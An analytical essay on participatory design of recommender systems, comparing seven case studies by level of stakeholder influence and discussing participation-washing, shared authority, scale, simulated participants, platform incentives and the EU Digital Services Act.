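| Case | Who took part | Who was missing | Stage | What they could decide | Who or what settled disagreements | Use of the system | Level |
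|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES workshops | Company staff, external stakeholders, developers | Unclear, since KInIT gave no numbers | Requirements | Ratings of 31 values, ideas for features | The researchers' analysis | A checklist, but no recommender | Involvement |
| Wikipedia | Organizers of volunteer projects | Newcomers | Requirements, and feedback during use | A veto on automatic invitations, and whom to invite | The researchers, who treated strong objections as vetoes | Six months, with no public record of use since | Involvement for organizers, none for newcomers |
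| Food donations | Charity staff, recipient organizations, volunteers, donors | The people who eat the food | Building and checking the models | Weights in their own models, and each group's share of the votes | A Borda vote, then the dispatcher | A test on past donations | Participation on the weights, involvement on the rest |
| Microlending | Kiva employees | Borrowers and lending partners | Defining and measuring fairness | Which indicators to propose | Kiva, after discussion | No dashboard as of the 2026 study, but Kiva's own row of loans became permanent | Participation for employees, none for borrowers |
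| Public radio | Editors | Listeners | Daily use | Three ratings for every clip | SR's scoring formula | Regular use from 2020 | Involvement for editors, none for listeners |
| Value sliders | Paid participants who use X | Authors of the posts | Testing a finished tool | Weights in their own feeds | Nothing, since everyone had a separate feed | Experiments only | Consultation |
| Feed experiment | Researchers as designers and judges, users as subjects | Users, when researchers chose the goal | Testing | Whether to take part | The judges and organizers | September 2024 to February 2025 | None for users |

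None of the seven cases reached co-production. In each, the researchers or the organization that ran the system chose its goal, and nobody else had an equal say in whether it went live.

The levels describe single decisions better than whole projects. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale (consult, include, collaborate, own). It counts stating a preference among ready-made options as consultation, so the pairwise comparisons in Pittsburgh were consultation by that standard. But participants there also decided how to divide the votes among the groups, which was a decision about power.

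People outside the research team had the most influence over a shared system in the Wikipedia and Pittsburgh cases. Both organizations depended on volunteers who could refuse to cooperate, and neither sold advertising. A person also made the final choice each time, so building participants' views into the algorithm was fairly safe.

The people with the most at stake were often missing. Four of the seven cases relied on stand-ins: published studies for Wikipedia's newcomers, pantry staff for their clients, employees for Kiva's borrowers, and editors for radio listeners. Delgado and colleagues found the same practice in other AI projects. One researcher told them that the team had started with the people it could easily contact and left out the group it most wanted to benefit. Using stand-ins saves time, but even people with the same job or background can want different things.

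The two systems that went into regular use, SR's ratings and Kiva's row of neglected loans, came mainly from the organizations themselves. Research teams built the others, which may have been short-lived because research projects end rather than because of participation. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five researchers who had worked with community groups. Three said that non-profits were no longer using the algorithms made for them. Typically the researchers had moved on, or the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Some partners still benefited by gaining funding or better records, as the Pittsburgh staff did by learning from graphs of their own judgments.

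### What reviews of other projects found

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers about AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the authors.

| What participants did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Had input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
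| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leaders chose who took part. The zero in the last row partly reflects how the reviewers found the papers, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about an AI system. The count of eight projects with input on the model is more informative. Many teams asked people what they valued, but few gave them a say in the part of the system that would use their answers.

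By this measure, the seven cases are unusually participatory. On Wikipedia, in Pittsburgh and in the slider experiments, people outside the research team changed how an algorithm ranked things. But most of the seven projects set out to turn values into a ranking, so they were more likely than other projects to let people influence it.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, building on an earlier review of 95 by Magana Arango and Shilton. Communities led 39 of the projects, and only 6 were public consultations. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and excluded ordinary user testing. This removed many of the shallow projects that Delgado and colleagues counted, so the newer collection can seem more encouraging. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the collection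 as a census.

In both reviews, people rarely took part in building the model. In Mushkani's collection, they took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. (A project could count at several stages.) Of the 26 papers on participation and social justice that Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) reviewed in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, 18 focused on defining the problem. Only four reported a partnership in which researchers and participants were truly equal, even though power is an unusually central concern in this literature.

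This gap is especially serious for a recommender. People can agree in a workshop that a feed should be calmer, but the engineer who later sets the weight on replies decides how calm it will be.

There is less evidence about companies. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed nine practitioners at companies that develop AI and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The companies' projects gave participants no power to make decisions. The practitioners most often mentioned asking people outside the company for feedback, usually subject experts rather than members of the public. Many interviewees were already interested in participation, so a broader sample might have found even less of it.

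Company practice has changed since then. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation. It is progress that more companies consult the public, but they are still free to ignore the answers.

### Unpaid work and the appearance of consent

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company or research team takes credit for involving people without giving them real influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labeling data and even ordinary use of a product, when the company trains its models on data from that use. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that gives people lasting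 influence.

By this account, everyone who scrolls through a commercial feed participates in it. They are usually not paid for the clicks that train the model, and they have no say over what the model is for. Calling this labor seems a stretch when someone is watching videos, since they would do the same if nobody recorded it. The complaint is stronger when a company asks people to rate posts or spend an afternoon in a workshop. Wikipedia's organizers did similar work when they rated candidates, but they got possible recruits in return. Sloane and colleagues want designers to recognize participation as work, which would at least make designers ask what participants get for it.

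The other part of the charge concerns consent. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) link the worry about participation-washing to industry's calls for more participation that leave the imbalance of power unresolved. Groves and colleagues discuss Birhane's examples of communities that helped build technology for African languages and the Māori language. Such projects may advance equity, but a company could also use the results in products that harm those communities.

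Some practitioners in Groves's study had seen companies manufacture consent. One recalled taking participants' views back to the company and being told to "go back and get a different answer". The same person said a company can talk to a few Black people, report that they said it was fine, and call itself responsible.

One way to test for participation-washing is to ask which decision would have been different without the participants. Wikipedia's organizers stopped the researchers from automating invitations, so their participation clearly mattered. HERMES is harder to judge because the published accounts don't list which features the researchers added or dropped because of the workshops. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave users less influence than either project, but its organizers never presented users as co-designers, so the charge of participation-washing doesn't apply.

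Several researchers told Delgado and colleagues that limited participation was better than none, and one of them admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours. Their argument is a fair defense of a two-hour workshop that improves a product and that nobody presents as anything more. But Delgado and colleagues point out that participation can leave people worse off than no participation, for instance if it exploits them or replaces a process with real authority. A platform may find it easier to refuse users a vote if it can cite a workshop.

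### Sharing authority over the whole system

Ekstrand and colleagues respond to these failures by asking for more participation, including in the decisions that designers usually keep for themselves. In what they call participatory recommendation, designers and stakeholders work as one team from the first idea to the review of the running system.

The team starts by asking what people need, without assuming that the answer is a recommender. If it decides to build one, it chooses which data to use, which items to include and how to prioritize them, and whether users and providers can opt out. The team also helps design the objective and the tests. Stakeholders have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the results are good enough to launch. After launch, the team keeps reviewing the system and can change or remove parts of it.

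One of their examples is a group of artists who want a recommender to help customers find their work. Suppose forty painters share an online shop and test two versions of the recommender for a month, with these invented results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings sold | 100 | 90 |
| Painters who sold at least one | 15 | 32 |

An engineer who measured total sales would launch version A. The painters might prefer version B, because it gives 17 more of them an income from the shop. Under consultation, they could say so, but the engineer could still launch version A. Under participatory recommendation, the painters would have helped choose the measure before the test and would have an equal say in the launch. Customers would need a say too, since version B might show them more paintings they don't like.

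Another example is a tool that helps schoolteachers find factual texts suited to their pupils' interests and reading level. Ekstrand and colleagues want teachers to help decide its machine-learning objectives and evaluation measures, as well as how it looks, because teachers know what their classes need.

The proposal is less specific about what happens when the team can't agree. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of goals may help, as long as the team writes it together. But painters who disagree about sales and fairness will probably disagree about which to rank first. They would still need a voting rule or a veto, and someone would have to choose it.

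Ekstrand and colleagues hypothesize that people will trust a recommender more if they or their communities had a real say in it. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), who also support participation, find limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*. One of them, Min Kyung Lee, led the Pittsburgh project. For now, the case for sharing authority therefore rests more on people's claim to a say in systems that affect them than on proof that it improves recommendations.

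### From forty painters to millions of users

Ekstrand and colleagues want to start with small systems, where representation is easier. It is harder at a larger scale partly because a small panel can miss minorities. If 1 percent of users belong to a minority, a random panel of 50 people has about a 60 percent chance of including none of them (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A panel of 1,000 would include about ten on average, but 1,000 people are too many to discuss a ranking formula together. Organizers can reserve places for groups they know about, though this doesn't help a group nobody has thought of.

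They think global systems might combine the results of many local projects. Part of this could work like the feeds on Bluesky, which users can choose or build. A group of birdwatchers, for example, could govern a birdwatching feed on its own. But feeds on the same platform share its moderation rules and data, and local groups can't make decisions about those separately.

The technical measures are another obstacle. Ekstrand and colleagues concede that even experienced designers find evaluation measures hard to interpret, and that nobody can judge some kinds of fairness by looking at a few recommendations. Suppose a group of artists makes 20 percent of the songs on a music service. A fair system fills each place in a list of ten independently, with a 20 percent chance of choosing one of the group's songs. About 38 percent of its lists will contain at most one of those songs. If an unfair system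 uses a 10 percent chance instead, about 26 percent of its lists will contain two or more. A panel that looked at a handful of lists could easily mistake the fair system for the unfair one.

This is a good reason for statisticians to calculate the results, but not for them to decide what to measure. The artists don't need to know the formula to say whether they would rather be in many lists or near the top of a few. Designers could then show them what different choices would do. Groves and colleagues found that participation is easier when people can see what a product is for. This gives recommenders an advantage over general-purpose AI, because most people know what a feed does.

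People's values also change, sometimes because they take part. A researcher on a resource-allocation project told Delgado and colleagues that participants might start out wanting resources nearby, then begin to wonder about poverty as they compared more cases. The researcher likened modeling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". A model that votes on someone's behalf can therefore become outdated, even if it was accurate at first.

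Ekstrand and colleagues propose regular reviews, which would help but add to the cost. Engineers can also change a feed's weights, as X often does, much faster than a panel can meet. A user panel couldn't sensibly debate every change, but it could set limits on the weights and require the company to return to the panel before exceeding them.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers hope to have language models answer in place of recruited participants. Supporters expect this to make research cheaper and data more diverse, according to Ekstrand and colleagues, who object that generated answers conflict with the purposes of representing, including and understanding people.

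The simpler objection is that a model's answers may be wrong, as the unchecked predictions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could have been. Researchers could compare a model's answers with real people's, and might find them accurate on familiar questions. The answers would be hardest to check for small groups that researchers rarely reach, where researchers would also be most tempted to use a model instead of people.

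Simulating people, even accurately, does not let them participate. The Pittsburgh models also stood in for people, but those people had supplied the judgments and most had approved the result. A simulated borrower has not agreed to anything and can't complain about the result or demand a vote on the next version. If Kiva used a thousand simulated borrowers to approve its photo policy, real borrowers would have no more power than before.

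Language models have more modest uses, such as testing a questionnaire before real people see it or providing material for people to discuss. *Scenarios in Computing Research (2025)*, a review of 59 papers, found two that had used language models to create scenarios about technology's future, both for participatory purposes. Participants can reject a scenario that a model has written, which they can't do with a simulated answer they never see.

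### Why large platforms keep these decisions

The most obvious reason is revenue. Most commercial platforms earn more when people use them more, so a panel with real authority might choose a feed that costs the company money. The practitioners in Groves's study often had to justify participation by its financial return. One noted that years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue. A researcher in Delgado's study said performance targets came from the top of the organization, so staff had to fight management on stakeholders' behalf.

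Participation also costs money before it produces anything useful, and often nobody is in charge of it. Groves and colleagues found that companies were unclear about who should lead such projects. Staff who took them on got little recognition, and many lacked experience with community groups. These obstacles would remain even at a company that wanted to share power.

Secrecy is another barrier. One practitioner thought that publishing the details of participatory work could give away intellectual property. A ranking formula is even more sensitive, because competitors could copy it and spammers could exploit it. These are good reasons to keep some details secret, but people can't share in a decision if they don't know the options. Openness alone isn't enough either, since X published its weights and users can see how much a reply counts but have no vote on it.

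Platforms also control the data. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that access to data and computing power gives designers and their employers an advantage over everyone else on the team. If a company says that a calmer feed would drive users away, a panel without access to the test results can't check that claim. The panel would need its own analyst and the right to request experiments, and few companies would offer either without being asked.

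Many platforms have given users more controls over their own feeds instead of sharing decisions. These controls are useful, and they require a company to give up much less power because the company still chooses the default that most people see.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, limits some of this discretion. Article 27 requires online platforms, except most small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why these matter. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily. The article doesn't require a platform to offer more than one.

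Article 38 goes further for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behavior. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, and so can a list of the most popular posts, even though it may include many arguments. The platform can keep its personalized feed as the default, and it doesn't have to let anyone set the weights.

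The Act also requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to society, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and minors. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and approved researchers can request data to study the risks, which partly addresses the problem of secrecy.

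Consultation appears mainly in the Act's preamble. Under Recital 90, platforms should, where appropriate, involve representatives of users and affected groups when they assess risks and design remedies, for example through surveys, focus groups and round tables. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. Even a platform that followed this one fully would only have to consult people, and nothing in the Act gives those consulted a vote on a feed's goal, its measure of success or its launch.

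Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to do more to encourage participation. Two suggested learning from the US approval process for medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. Another expected companies to look for ways around any such rule. Platforms could easily satisfy a duty to hold focus groups without changing anything, but they would find it harder to evade a duty to publish what participants asked for, what the company changed and why it refused the rest.
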